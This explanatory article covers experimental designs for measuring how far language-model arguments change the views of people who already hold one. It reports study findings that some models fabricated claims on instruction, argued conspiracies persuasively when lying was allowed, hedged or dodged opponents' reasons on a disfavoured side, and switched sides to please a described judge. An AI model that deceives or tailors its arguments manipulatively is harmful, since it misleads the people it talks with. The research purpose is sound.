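# Measuring how persuasive language-model arguments are to people who already hold a view

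## Why agreement with an argument does not show that it persuaded

Researchers have run many experiments to measure how far arguments written by large language models change what people think. In the simplest kind, people read an argument or talk with a model and then say whether they agree with its conclusion. Some of the people who agree at the end already agreed at the start, so their agreement doesn't show that the argument persuaded them. Persuasion research had this problem long before language models existed. Psychologists encountered it in the 1970s with printed summaries of research on capital punishment, and computer scientists did in the 2010s with online debates.

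A *topic* is a proposition that a person can agree or disagree with, such as "the death penalty should be abolished". An argument's *stance* is the side it defends, for or against the proposition. A listener's *prior belief* is how far they agree with the proposition before they see any argument, which an experimenter has to ask about first. An argument is *aligned* with a listener if it defends the side they already favour and *misaligned* if it defends the other, so the same text can be aligned for some people and misaligned for others. *Strategy* is how an argument makes its case, whichever side it is on, such as by citing statistics, telling the story of one prisoner, or tailoring the argument to the listener's age and job.

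*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) uses "aligned" in another sense, to describe an argument that matches the leaning of the model that produces it. This differs from matching the listener's view, since a model can argue against its own leaning for a view the listener already holds.

### Agreement, ratings and change of view

Researchers use "persuasiveness" for at least three outcomes: whether people agree with the conclusion after reading an argument, how convincing they rate the argument, and how much their view has changed since before they read it. These outcomes can easily differ. Suppose people rate their agreement with a conclusion from 0 to 100 before and after reading an argument for it. Someone who stays at 80 agrees with the conclusion and may call the argument excellent, but their view has not changed. Someone who goes from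 10 to 30 has moved 20 points toward the conclusion, even though they still disagree with it and may think the argument is poor.

People who already hold a view can come to hold it more strongly after hearing an argument for it. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) uses a standard definition of persuasion as communication that "shapes, reinforces, or changes" beliefs, attitudes or behaviour. By that definition, a person whose agreement rises from 70 to 80 after such an argument may have been persuaded. The definition does not cover a person whose agreement was 80 all along.

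Ratings of convincingness are easy to collect, since they take one question after the argument, and some studies of language models collect nothing else. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of persuasion and deception by language models, warns that the relationship between such ratings and an argument's effect is fairly weak. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), another survey, calls them a proxy, because a reader can find a message very persuasive without changing their stance. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), a study of people in conversation with a model, one participant rated a reply "Persuasive" and then argued for their original view again. Ratings can also understate an argument's effect. In that study's analysis of participants whose opinions shifted, the model's logical appeals had a 50% rate of stance change but a 34% rate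 of perceived persuasiveness.

Ranking arguments by their ratings can give the wrong order even when ratings correlate strongly with movement. Suppose three people read argument X, rate it 4, 6 and 8 out of 10, and move by 3, 5 and 7 points. Three others read argument Y, rate it 3, 5 and 7, and move by 4, 6 and 8 points. Across the six people, ratings and movement correlate at about 0.83. But X has the higher average rating (6 against 5), even though Y moved people further on average (6 points against 5).

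### A gap that comes entirely from the audience

Measuring agreement after an argument fails in a different way, because the result depends on who heard the argument. Suppose a researcher compares two strategies, A and B, that work equally well. With either strategy, 90% of aligned listeners and 20% of misaligned listeners end up agreeing with the argument. But 80% of the people who get strategy A are aligned, compared with only 20% of those who get strategy B. With 100 listeners each, 76 people agree after strategy A and 34 after strategy B.

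| Strategy | Aligned listeners | Aligned who agree | Misaligned listeners | Misaligned who agree | Total who agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 72 | 20 | 4 | 76 |
| B | 20 | 18 | 80 | 16 | 34 |

The totals for A and B, 76% and 34%, differ only because A's audience has a larger aligned share. If *p* is that share, the agreement rate under either strategy is 0.9*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*), or 0.2 + 0.7*p*. Anyone who saw only the totals would take A to be more than twice as persuasive. The difference in audiences can also hide a real difference in persuasiveness. If B won over ten more listeners in every hundred in both groups, its rates would be 100% among aligned listeners and 30% among the rest, but its total would rise only to 44%, still 32 points below A's.

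Comparing the strategies separately among aligned and misaligned listeners removes the false gap, but it doesn't show that either strategy persuaded anybody. The 90% of aligned listeners who agreed may all have agreed beforehand. The 20% of misaligned listeners who agreed might have crossed the midpoint without any argument, since survey answers are noisy and extreme first answers tend to be followed by milder ones (regression to the mean).

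### What prior belief does to the judging of arguments

The figures of 90% and 20% are invented, but listeners on opposite sides do judge the same material very differently. The best-known evidence is Lord, Ross and Lepper's *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979). According to the appendix to Guess and Coppock's *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020), the experimenters surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with firm, consistent views on capital punishment, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it does not. The experimenters varied which research method went with which finding, so that neither side always had the better method.

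The students rated how convincing each study was on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters of capital punishment gave the pro-deterrence study an average of 1.4 and the other study −1.8. Opponents gave the same two studies −2.1 and 0.1. Lord and colleagues called this biased assimilation, meaning that people accept evidence that fits their view and discount evidence of the same quality that doesn't.

They also concluded that mixed evidence drives the two camps further apart, but the support for this is much weaker. After reading everything, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour and opponents 1.7 points further against. But the students were estimating their own change, and all of them saw the same mixed evidence, so there was no control group. Both camps also reported moving towards a study's result when they had seen only the result, without the methods and criticisms. Guess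 and Coppock repeated the procedure with 118 people and reproduced both the lopsided ratings and the self-reported polarization. But when they randomly assigned people to different mixes of evidence, both camps moved towards the evidence. A person can apparently rate a study poorly and still learn from it, which is one more reason to treat ratings and changes of view separately.

In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, Edwards and Smith (1996) proposed a mechanism for the ratings. Reading an argument automatically brings related beliefs to mind. If the argument conflicts with those beliefs, the reader deliberately searches memory for material against it and rates the argument as weaker because of what they find. An argument that agrees with the reader's beliefs triggers no such search. Conflicting arguments should therefore take longer to judge and provoke more thoughts,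 most of them refutations. The results of two experiments fitted these predictions.

Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, studied how people judge arguments about affirmative action and gun control, in two experiments with 126 and 136 students. Participants rated the strength of four arguments for and four against, matched for length and complexity, on a scale from 0 to 100. Although they were told to put their feelings aside and be fair, they rated arguments that supported their own views as stronger, which Taber and Lodge call the prior attitude effect. They also showed a disconfirmation bias, accepting supporting arguments more or less at face value while arguing with opposing ones. The average difference in reading time was only a second or two, but politically knowledgeable participants and those with strong prior attitudes spent 25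 to 50% longer on opposing arguments. When participants listed their thoughts about those arguments, nearly all were hostile.

The effect was far from universal. In the first experiment, prior attitudes towards affirmative action accounted for 53% of the variance in argument ratings among the best-informed third of participants and 8% among the least informed. These groups were small (24 and 17 people), and the least informed did show the effect on gun control in the same experiment. Still, people with little knowledge or weak attitudes generally judged the two sides more evenly, so an experiment on people without strong views could easily miss the effect.

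In another task from the same experiments, participants could open eight of sixteen arguments, each labelled with a well-known source such as the National Rifle Association. Well-informed participants chose like-minded sources 70 to 75% of the time. This suggests how an audience like strategy A's could arise. When people choose what they read, most of an argument's readers may agree with its position before they read it.

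Taber and Lodge concede that some of this may be reasonable. A person who has thought hard about an issue has reason to distrust a new argument from the other side, especially in politics. But prior belief affects the rating whether or not the habit is rational, and researchers who ignore it will mistake its effect for the argument's.

### From the laboratory to online debates

Computer scientists studying persuasive language had mostly looked for features of a text that predict whether it persuades people. In *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, Durmus and Cardie (2018) asked how much a text's success depends on the reader. They collected 67,315 debates from debate.org, a site where two users argued for and against a claim and other users voted. The dataset also included 198,759 votes and information on 36,294 users, many of whom had stated their political and religious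 ideology and their positions on a list of controversial issues.

Voters recorded their stance before and after each debate, and they awarded points for conduct, spelling, sources and, most heavily, convincing arguments. The winner can be defined as the debater who collected more points, which is close to rated convincingness, or as the one who changed more voters' stances, which measures change of view.

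To control for ideology, Durmus and Cardie selected debates between opponents of different ideologies, say an atheist and a Christian, and kept only voters who shared one of the two. They trained statistical models to predict each voter's verdict. Some models used only how well the voter's ideology or opinions matched each debater's. Others used only the language of the debate, such as its length, politeness, pronouns and references to evidence. For political ideology, the models predicted which debater the voter gave more points. For religious ideology, they included only voters who had changed their stance, and the models predicted which debater had convinced them.

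| Outcome predicted | Debates | Always guessing the commoner side | Match between voter and debater | Language alone | Best possible from language alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More points | Politics | 50.9% | 80.4% | 59.6% | 75.4% |
| More points | All categories | 51.8% | 74.0% | 56.9% | 74.5% |
| Changed stance | Religion | 56.1% | 65.4% | 65.4% | 92.9% |
| Changed stance | All categories | 57.3% | 63.0% | 61.0% | 95.8% |

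Durmus and Cardie conclude that prior beliefs matter more than language. The difference is very large for the points voters give debaters, but for changed stances it is only two percentage points across all categories, and there is no difference in debates about religion. Their results therefore support the conclusion much more strongly for which debater voters reward than for which debater changes voters' minds.

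Even the large margin should be discounted somewhat. A model that sees only the text must make the same prediction for every voter in a debate, so in politics it could not have scored above 75.4%, less than ideology alone achieved. The language features were also fairly crude, mostly counts of words and phrases. In addition, voters chose which debates to read and could look up the debaters' profiles.

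In politics debates, length alone predicted points with 57.4% accuracy, comfortably above the baseline, but adding it to a model that already included the match in ideology did not improve the predictions. This is the most useful result for anyone comparing strategies, because a researcher without the audience profiles could have reported that length predicts success without discovering that ideology made it redundant.

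Kornilova, Argyle and Eidelman (2022), in *An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion*, later used a method from exam scoring to separate the effect of the listener from that of the argument within the statistical model. In its simplest form, the probability that argument *j* succeeds with listener *i* is σ(α*ᵢ* − β*ⱼ*), where α*ᵢ* is how persuadable the listener is, β*ⱼ* is how hard the argument is to accept, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. For the debate.org data they used a version with an extra term, which lets an argument appeal to one part of the audience and put off another. The method needs people who respond to several arguments and arguments that several people have seen, so they built the data around voters with at least ten debates. However, they measured success by which debater got more points, and a debater can get points from voters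 who already agreed.

Lukin, Anand and colleagues (2017) measured change of view directly in *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder*. Online workers answered a question such as "Should the death penalty be allowed?" on a slider, read a text, and answered again with the text still on the screen. The text was a professionally written summary of both sides, a factual exchange from a debating forum, or an emotional one. Across 5,185 responses, people who started near either end of the scale moved by 0.43 points on average, and the rest moved by 0.51. The balanced summaries shifted opinions more than either kind of exchange did, and this ranking did not depend reliably on how entrenched the reader was.

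Lukin and colleagues also found that adding readers' personality scores to a model improved its predictions of belief change from emotional arguments. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.44 to 0.56, compared with a gain of only 0.01 for balanced summaries. Two strategies can therefore seem to differ in persuasiveness because different sorts of people happened to read the arguments, even if the experimenter has balanced the groups on prior belief.

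The movements of 0.43 and 0.51 are hard to interpret as persuasion. No group answered twice without reading anything, so part of the movement may be noise. The texts also gave readers no single side to move towards, because the summaries presented both sides by design and most of the forum exchanges paired one user's claim with another's rebuttal.

### Arguing both sides to both sides

An experimenter can deal with the audience problem by choosing which people get arguments for which side. With people on both sides of a topic and arguments for both sides, there are four combinations of person and argument.

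| | Argument for the proposition | Argument against the proposition |
|---|---|---|
| **Listener agrees with the proposition** | Aligned | Misaligned |
| **Listener disagrees with the proposition** | Misaligned | Aligned |

If each strategy appears equally often in all four cells, half of every strategy's audience is aligned. Strategies A and B from the earlier example then both correctly score 55%.

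A study that compares aligned and misaligned listeners needs the model to argue both sides of the topic, so that each camp supplies listeners of both kinds. If the model argues only for abolishing the death penalty, all the aligned listeners are abolitionists and all the misaligned ones support the penalty. Any difference between the groups could then come from alignment or from whatever else separates the two camps, such as religion or age. Arguing both sides also helps if one side is easier to defend, because aligned and misaligned listeners then hear the easier case equally often.

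Edwards and Smith built an early version of this table. From 45 statements that 112 students had rated, they chose seven with similar numbers of supporters and opponents, and checked that neither side was systematically better informed. They wrote one short argument for each side of each issue. Four to six weeks later, 54 of the students rated how strong all fourteen arguments were, so each student judged one aligned and one misaligned argument per issue. The study did not compare strategies.

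"Matched stance design" is a descriptive label, not an established name, for experiments that fill all four cells and spread the strategies evenly across them. Few published studies have every feature of the design.

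## Choosing topics and producing comparable arguments for both sides

To fill all four cells, an experimenter needs topics on which people disagree and a case for each side of every topic. Both take work, because on many questions almost everyone is on the same side, and a model given equivalent instructions for two sides often argues one of them better.

### Topics that divide the listeners

If 95% of people agree with a proposition, an experiment with 1,000 participants will include only about 50 who disagree. Half of them hear the case for the proposition and half the case against, so if the experiment compares five strategies, only about five of them hear each strategy on each side. If a share *p* of *N* participants agrees with the proposition, and the two camps' answers are equally noisy, the variance of the difference between the camps' average changes in opinion is proportional to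 1/(*Np*(1 − *p*)). For the same precision, an 80–20 split needs about 1.6 times as many participants as an even split, and a 95–5 split needs more than five times as many. Lopsided topics also create a ceiling effect, since people who already agree almost completely have little room on the scale to agree more.

Polls or a pilot survey can identify such topics before the experiment starts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, in which language models tried to persuade people on political issues. For the first conversations, they took ten statements from YouGov surveys. They wanted a range of policy areas, moderate public support for each statement, and a balance of liberal and conservative positions.

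The researchers later needed hundreds more topics, so they collected 611 from YouGov's website and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remove those that were irrelevant to current British politics, too specific to Britain or about named individuals. That left 384. They also listed 15 policy areas. GPT-4o divided each area into six sub-topics and wrote two liberal and two conservative statements on each sub-topic, which added 360. The researchers then read all 744, dropped the unclear and awkward ones, and kept 697.

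In these experiments, the researchers fixed in advance which stance the model argued for, so liberal and conservative positions balance across the set of issues. This keeps a general liberal or conservative tilt from skewing the overall average. A matched stance design also needs balance within each topic.

Using a large set of topics also helps because effects vary from topic to topic, so a result from one may not hold for another. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) used a single topic, feminism, in spoken conversations between GPT-4o and people in the UK. The topic did divide the 616 participants, whose starting views averaged 4.70 on a scale from 0 (feminism has not gone far enough) to 10 (it has gone too far), with a standard deviation of 2.68.

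### Wording the proposition

The wording of a question shouldn't make one side look like the normal answer. Frantzi and colleagues put both sides into the question instead of simply asking "Is feminism good or bad?" But someone who thinks feminism has gone about as far as it should would disagree with both of the positions the model defended. If people instead rate their agreement with a single proposition, every argument is either for it or against it.

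Absolute words are another source of imbalance. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated debates about the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire. One proposition is that a company's only social responsibility should be to deliver profits to its shareholders. An opponent needs to name just one other responsibility, while a defender has to rule them all out. Replacing "only" with "main" would make the debate more even. Elbouanani and colleagues kept the standard wording so that they could compare their results with earlier work, and they told the model that wrote the arguments to respect words such as "always", "never" and "only". Otherwise the model might have defended a milder claim than the one listeners were judging.

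### Mirrored prompts

The obvious way to get comparable arguments is to give the model the same instructions for both sides and change only the side. Frantzi and colleagues did almost exactly this. They told GPT-4o that its partner wanted to discuss feminism and that the model supported one of the two positions. They also told it to maintain its stance "if tenable", keep its replies short and keep the conversation going. Only the name of the position differed between the prompts. Another group talked with a version of GPT-4o that had no assigned stance, and a control group recorded their own views aloud without talking to a model.

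The effects were very unequal. Compared with the control group, people who heard that feminism had not gone far enough moved 0.96 points towards that view, while those who heard that it had gone too far moved only 0.38 points the other way. Conversations without an assigned stance also moved people towards "not far enough", by 0.37 points.

GPT-4o argued differently on the two sides, too. Frantzi and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to label the transcripts, after checking its labels against human coding. GPT-4o brought in new evidence in 98% of conversations when it argued "not far enough" and in 88% when it argued "too far". When it argued "too far", it hedged (softened its points with cautious language) in 89% of conversations and changed the subject to escape an argument in 55%. In the other two groups, it hedged in 56 to 66% and changed the subject in 21 to 27%.

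The biggest gap was in how often GPT-4o responded to people's reasons. With people who already agreed with its assigned position, it did so in 95.0% of conversations when it argued "not far enough" and 91.7% when it argued "too far". With people who disagreed, the figures were 82.7% and only 24.5%. An experimenter who checked only the conversations with people who agreed would have concluded that the two sides were well matched.

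The phrase "if tenable" may have contributed. Although it appears in both prompts, it lets a model back away from whichever side is harder for it to defend. Including the same instruction never to concede in both prompts removes that option.

Having the model argue each side equally often removes some of the bias from such a gap. Suppose a conversation moves people by *s* points towards the argued side, and everything that favours "not far enough" adds *b* points in that direction whichever side the model argues. Then *s* + *b* = 0.96 and *s* − *b* = 0.38, so *s* is 0.67 and *b* is 0.29. An experiment with only one side would have given 0.96 or 0.38 as the effect of talking to the model. The estimate of *b* is fairly close to the 0.37 points that people moved when the model had no assigned stance. This calculation assumes that the two influences add up.

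### Checking the arguments

Even with mirrored prompts, the experimenter still has to compare the arguments the model produces. Fixed texts can be compared before anyone reads them. In live conversations the model's replies depend on the listener, so the experimenter has to pilot the conversations and compare the transcripts in all four cells, separately for each strategy.

The most basic check is whether each argument defends its assigned side. Elbouanani and colleagues gave 100 generated arguments to human annotators who did not know the assigned side, and the annotators identified it correctly in 96% of cases. If 4% of arguments really defended the wrong side, the measured effect would shrink by about 8%, because those arguments would push listeners in the opposite direction.

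The lengths of the two sides' arguments are easy to compare. A word limit helps keep them similar, but a model can still write up to the limit on one side and stop early on the other. Experimenters can also control for length in the statistical analysis and see whether the result changes. When Elbouanani and colleagues did this, their main comparison changed by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

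Counting factual claims takes more effort. Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to pick out every checkable claim in their conversations (466,769 in total) and a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. They hired two professional fact-checkers to count and rate the claims in 198 messages. The model's counts correlated with the fact-checkers' at 0.87 and its accuracy ratings at 0.84, which is good enough for comparing averages across hundreds of arguments.

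The claim counts are useful because, across the eight prompts that Hackenburg and colleagues compared, each additional claim per conversation was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion on a 0–100 agreement scale. If the case for one side had ten more claims than the case for the other, this relationship would predict a gap of about three points. This estimate is rough because the prompts also differed in other ways.

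Accuracy seems to matter less to how persuasive an argument is. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it did not become significantly more persuasive. Still, if one side's arguments contain more falsehoods, the experiment compares honest persuasion with partly dishonest persuasion and misinforms some participants more than others.

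Within a strategy, the number of claims should be similar for both sides, but it can differ between strategies. A strategy of citing evidence ought to produce more claims than a strategy of telling stories, and forcing the counts to match would remove the difference the experiment is meant to study. But if the evidence strategy produces twelve claims for a proposition and five against it, the model is not carrying out the same strategy on both sides.

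Refusals can unbalance an experiment even when the remaining arguments look fine. If a model refuses to argue one side of a topic a third of the time and the experimenter drops those cases, fewer participants read that side, and its arguments come only from the prompts the model answered. The experimenter can generate new arguments or switch both sides to a different model. If refusals persist, it is better to drop the whole topic, under a rule set before anyone sees the results.

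When a model hedges more on one side of a topic, sometimes the only way to get equally firm arguments is to give it a stronger instruction on that side. This is acceptable in a study that compares persuasion strategies, because similar arguments matter more there than identical prompts. If the study is meant to find out what a model does with a given instruction, researchers should keep the hedging because it is part of the result.

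### When one side has the better evidence

Two arguments can have the same length, the same number of claims and perfect accuracy but still differ greatly in strength, because their facts can differ in relevance and weight. For example, eight true statements about the harms of smoking make a better case than eight true statements in its favour. Experimenters can't equalise strength directly either. They would have to test each text on people to learn how persuasive it is, and choosing texts that persuade equally would fix in advance part of what the experiment should measure.

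*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026) tested language models that argued for and against conspiracy theories. When the prompts allowed lying, the models could substantially raise or lower people's belief, and the arguments against the conspiracies had no consistent advantage. When the prompt required accurate information, the case for the conspiracies became much less effective, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to make it. On a topic like this, an experimenter probably cannot get honest and similarly strong arguments for both sides.

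For most purposes, it is better to use honest arguments, hold both sides to the same accuracy rule, and not pad the weaker case. Experimenters who want the sides to be more evenly matched can choose questions about values, such as how to weigh liberty against equality, rather than questions with a well-supported factual answer. A matched stance design uses each strategy equally often on both sides, so the weaker case does not favour any strategy when results are averaged.

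An average across both sides can still hide differences between them. Citing evidence may be much less persuasive for the side with little evidence, while storytelling may work about equally well for both. Researchers should therefore report results for each side as well as the average.

### The model's own leaning

A model might argue one side better because of the evidence, but also because it favours that side. Models lean towards particular answers even when nobody assigns them a side, as GPT-4o did on feminism. This leaning acts like a prior belief held by the model, in addition to the listener's, and its effect can easily be mistaken for a difference between strategies. Suppose two strategies are equally good, and with either one a model moves people by 8 points when it argues for the side it favours and by 4 points when it argues for the other. If it argues for its favoured side in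 three quarters of the conversations with strategy A but only one quarter with strategy B, A moves people by 7 points on average and B by 5.

Frantzi and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-4o's leaning caused the gap they saw because, as they point out, there may be fewer good arguments that feminism has gone too far. Repeating the experiment with a model that leans the other way would help, since the gap would probably reverse if the model's leaning caused it and stay the same if the topic did.

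Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, measured models' leanings directly. They collected 300 questions without an agreed right answer, 250 of them moral dilemmas and 50 contested questions such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They asked four models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash) each question five times and took each model's most common answer as its leaning. Then they asked paraphrased versions and discarded every question on which any of the models answered inconsistently, which left 145.

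The models then debated each other in pairs, with three turns each of about 200 words. In the simultaneous format, neither debater could see what the other was writing in the current round. Each pair debated every question twice, swapping sides in between, because Carro and colleagues expected some sides to be easier to defend. A less capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, read each debate and chose a side, once with the arguments in their original order and once in reverse. With six pairs, this gave 24 verdicts per question.

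Carro and colleagues compared the debaters using Elo ratings, which come from chess. If two debaters have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the predicted probability that debater 1 wins is 1/(1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)), so a debater with a 200-point lead should win about 76% of the time. o3 scored 110.7, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 12.9, GPT-4o −35.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash −88.3. Carro and colleagues then rated each model twice, once for debates in which it defended the side it leaned towards and once for debates in which it defended the other side. All four models had higher ratings when they defended the side they leaned towards. The same pattern appeared in consultancy, a format in which a single model makes its case and answers the judge's questions.

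The next test by Carro and colleagues gave the opposite result. They showed another model, GPT-5-chat, pairs of arguments by the same debater on the same question, one for the side the debater leaned towards and one for the other side, without revealing which was which. GPT-5-chat consistently rated the arguments against the debater's own leaning as clearer and more relevant, and tended to rate them as better supported by evidence. Carro and colleagues suggest a parallel with human liars, who often produce longer and more elaborate stories, but they doubt how far it applies to language models.

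An experimenter who had used these quality ratings to check the balance between sides would have misjudged which side was likely to win. The result also differs from that of the feminism conversations, where GPT-4o used less evidence and hedged more when it argued against its leaning. The instructions may explain some of the difference, since Carro and colleagues told their debaters that winning was the main objective and forbade them to concede.

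### How much the question decided

Every judge in these experiments was a language model, so the results do not show that people find models more persuasive when they argue for their own side. The judges' behaviour also suggests that the arguments often had limited influence. For each question, Carro and colleagues calculated the share of the judge's verdicts that went to the side it chose more often. This share cannot fall below 50%, and a judge that flipped a coin would score somewhat higher, because one side usually gets more verdicts by chance. The last column below gives that chance level, calculated from the number of verdicts. In the sequential format, the second debater could read the first one's argument before replying.

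| Format | Verdicts per question | Judge chose the same side | Expected from coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 8 | 77.7% | 64% |
| Sequential debate | 12 | 85.9% | 61% |
| Simultaneous debate | 24 | 84.5% | 58% |

In the simultaneous debates, about 20 of the 24 verdicts on each question went to the same side. The debaters swapped sides, so the verdicts would have split evenly if skill alone had decided them. In consultancy, the consultant argued each side in four of the eight sessions per question, yet the judge chose the same side in about six. So in at least two sessions per question, on average, the judge rejected the only case it had heard.

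Carro and colleagues attribute much of this consistency to the judge's prior beliefs. That explanation would also weaken their main finding. The four debaters often shared a leaning. For example, when keeping a promise conflicted with obeying the law, they consistently chose the law. If the judge leaned the same way, a debater arguing for its own side was also arguing for the side the judge already preferred, and would have won more often without arguing better. Carro and colleagues measured the debaters' leanings but not the judge's, so they can't rule this out.

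Their choice of questions probably made the problem worse. Some of the dilemmas have an answer that few people would dispute, such as whether to look up answers during an online exam or mock a stranger's height. The consistency test discarded every question that a model answered inconsistently, which may have left a larger share of such dilemmas. The test is a sensible way to find stable leanings, but it can make it harder to find topics with listeners on both sides.

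Another reason for the experimenter to assign the sides is that a model's choice of side can depend on the listener as well as on the model's own leaning. Carro and colleagues let models choose a side in some formats, and described the judge to them as a person whose character clashed with the model's leaning. The models then switched sides much more often than they did without a description. When models choose their sides, both the listener and the model's leaning can therefore affect the comparison between strategies.

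### Separating the speaker's ideology from the side defended

A similar confound arises when the strategy itself favours a side. If an experimenter asks a model to argue like a conservative, it will usually defend conservative positions, so any difference from a left-wing speaker could come from the style of reasoning or from the position. Elbouanani and colleagues separated style from position in their simulated debates, but they used language models as both speakers and listeners, and simulated listeners may not react as people do.

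Elbouanani and colleagues gave each simulated speaker one of five political orientations, from radical left to radical right, and had it argue with the listener over five turns. In Persona mode, the speaker received a political profile and took whichever side followed from it. In Argument mode, speakers of every orientation defended both sides of every proposition. For example, a left-wing speaker might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, and a right-wing speaker might oppose it as overreach by the state.

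Elbouanani and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write three one-sentence arguments for each combination of proposition, side and ideological orientation, 1,860 in total. They instructed the model to let ideology determine the reasons given for a side, but not which side to take. During the debates, speakers could elaborate on their three arguments but could not add a fourth, which kept them from returning to their orientation's usual case. Human annotators who did not know the assigned orientation correctly identified it in 92% of the arguments they checked.

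The main outcome was adoption, meaning that the listener accepted the speaker's argument without serious reservations or took it further. In Persona mode, left-wing speakers had an adoption rate 36.5 percentage points higher than right-wing speakers, after statistical adjustment. In Argument mode the gap was 13.6 points. Much of the apparent advantage of left-wing speakers in Persona mode therefore probably came from the positions they chose. The final adoption rates in Argument mode show how much the position mattered:

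| Speaker's orientation | Defending the progressive side | Defending the conservative side |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 80.1% | 37.0% |
| Radical right | 45.9% | 10.8% |
| All orientations | 68.4% | 26.7% |

In Persona mode, ideology is confounded with both the side argued and the speaker's choice of arguments, so a left-wing speaker may have had better arguments as well as a more welcome conclusion. Some orientations also often took the side that the listener already held, where adoption is weak evidence of persuasion. Among listeners that started on the opposite side in Argument mode, left-wing speakers still had a conversion rate 9.4 points higher than right-wing speakers.

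The remaining gap could mean that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote weaker arguments for the right. To test whether the listener's training mattered, Elbouanani and colleagues trained copies of one listener model, Qwen3-8B, on matched political articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia produced with AI. With the same speaker profiles and prompts, the left's advantage in adoption was 13.1 points after training on Wikipedia and −1.2 points after training on Grokipedia. The gap disappeared when only the listener changed, so weaker arguments alone cannot explain it.

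## Choosing listeners and recording their views

Experimenters who work with people decide whom to recruit, what to ask them and when to ask, but they can't retrain their listeners the way Elbouanani and colleagues retrained a language model.

### Recruiting both camps

A short screening survey of a large pool of people is usually the easiest way to find both supporters and opponents of each proposition. The experimenter then invites equal numbers of each. Because the sample is evenly split, its average doesn't describe the public. If an argument moves supporters by 4 points and opponents by 8, the average in the experiment is 6 points, but in a country where 70% support the proposition and 30% oppose it, the average would be 5.2.

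Screening answers are a poor baseline for measuring change. Suppose the pool averages 50 on a 0–100 scale, and answers on two occasions correlate at 0.8. People who answer 90 at screening will average about 82 when asked again, even if they have heard no argument. An experimenter who used 90 as the baseline would mistake this 8-point drop for an effect of the argument. Asking again at the start of the experiment and using that answer as the baseline largely avoids this error, and a control group recruited in the same way shows how much of it remains.

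### Scales, confidence and the middle

A 0–100 scale can register small changes that a coarse scale misses. Someone who goes from 62 to 70 has moved 8 points, but on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" they would probably tick "agree" both times. The extra precision is partly false, because people don't know their own views to the nearest point and tend to pick round numbers. Asking several questions about the same topic reduces noise more than using a finer scale does. If one answer typically differs from a person's settled view by 10 points, and the errors are independent, the average of four answers typically differs from it by 5.

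Researchers should word some of the questions as the opposite proposition and reverse the scores for those questions, because wording affects the answers. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, asked 391 people in the UK about three topics and gave a random half a negated version of each statement. On two topics, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs, people who saw the favourable wording reported more support. The wording had no significant effect on how much people's views changed later, but it could still cause researchers to misclassify some people as supporters or opponents.

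An agreement rating also doesn't show how firmly people hold a view. Of two people who rate their agreement at 80, one may be sure and the other may have just picked the number. An argument can make the first person less sure without changing their rating. Researchers can detect this by asking separately about confidence before and after the argument. It is also worth asking beforehand how much the topic matters to the listener, since Taber and Lodge found that people with strong attitudes resisted opposing arguments the most.

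People near the midpoint don't clearly belong to either camp. Suppose again that an answer misses a person's settled view by about 10 points (one standard deviation of normally distributed noise). Someone whose settled view is 52 will answer below 50 about 42% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for someone at 80. It makes sense to set a neutral band in advance, say 45 to 55, randomly choose which side each listener in it hears an argument for, and report those listeners as a third group. Sliders also shouldn't start at 50, because an untouched slider then looks like a neutral opinion.

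Asking the same question again days or weeks later shows whether a change lasted. The control group has to answer it too, since opinions drift even without the argument. Some people will drop out, so the later effect should be compared with the immediate effect among those who came back. Suppose the immediate effect was 8 points in the whole sample but 10 among the people who returned, and the effect among those people is 5 points a month later. Half of the effect has lasted, but dividing 5 by 8 would suggest that more than 60% had.

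### What a first question costs

A matched stance design needs to record participants' views before they read an argument, so that it can group them by stance. Adjusting for these first answers also makes the results much more precise. If answers before and after the argument correlate at ρ, the adjustment removes a share ρ² of the variance in the later answers. The study then needs only 1 − ρ² times as many participants for the same precision. With a correlation of 0.8, it needs 36% as many.

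Many researchers have nevertheless avoided asking people for their views beforehand. The first question might start people thinking about the topic, make them want to look consistent, or reveal the study's purpose, leading them to give the answers they think the experimenter wants. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, tested these concerns in six studies. They found that designs with repeated questions tended to give the same results as designs without them, but with greater precision. They encouraged researchers to use repeated questions, and many have done so.

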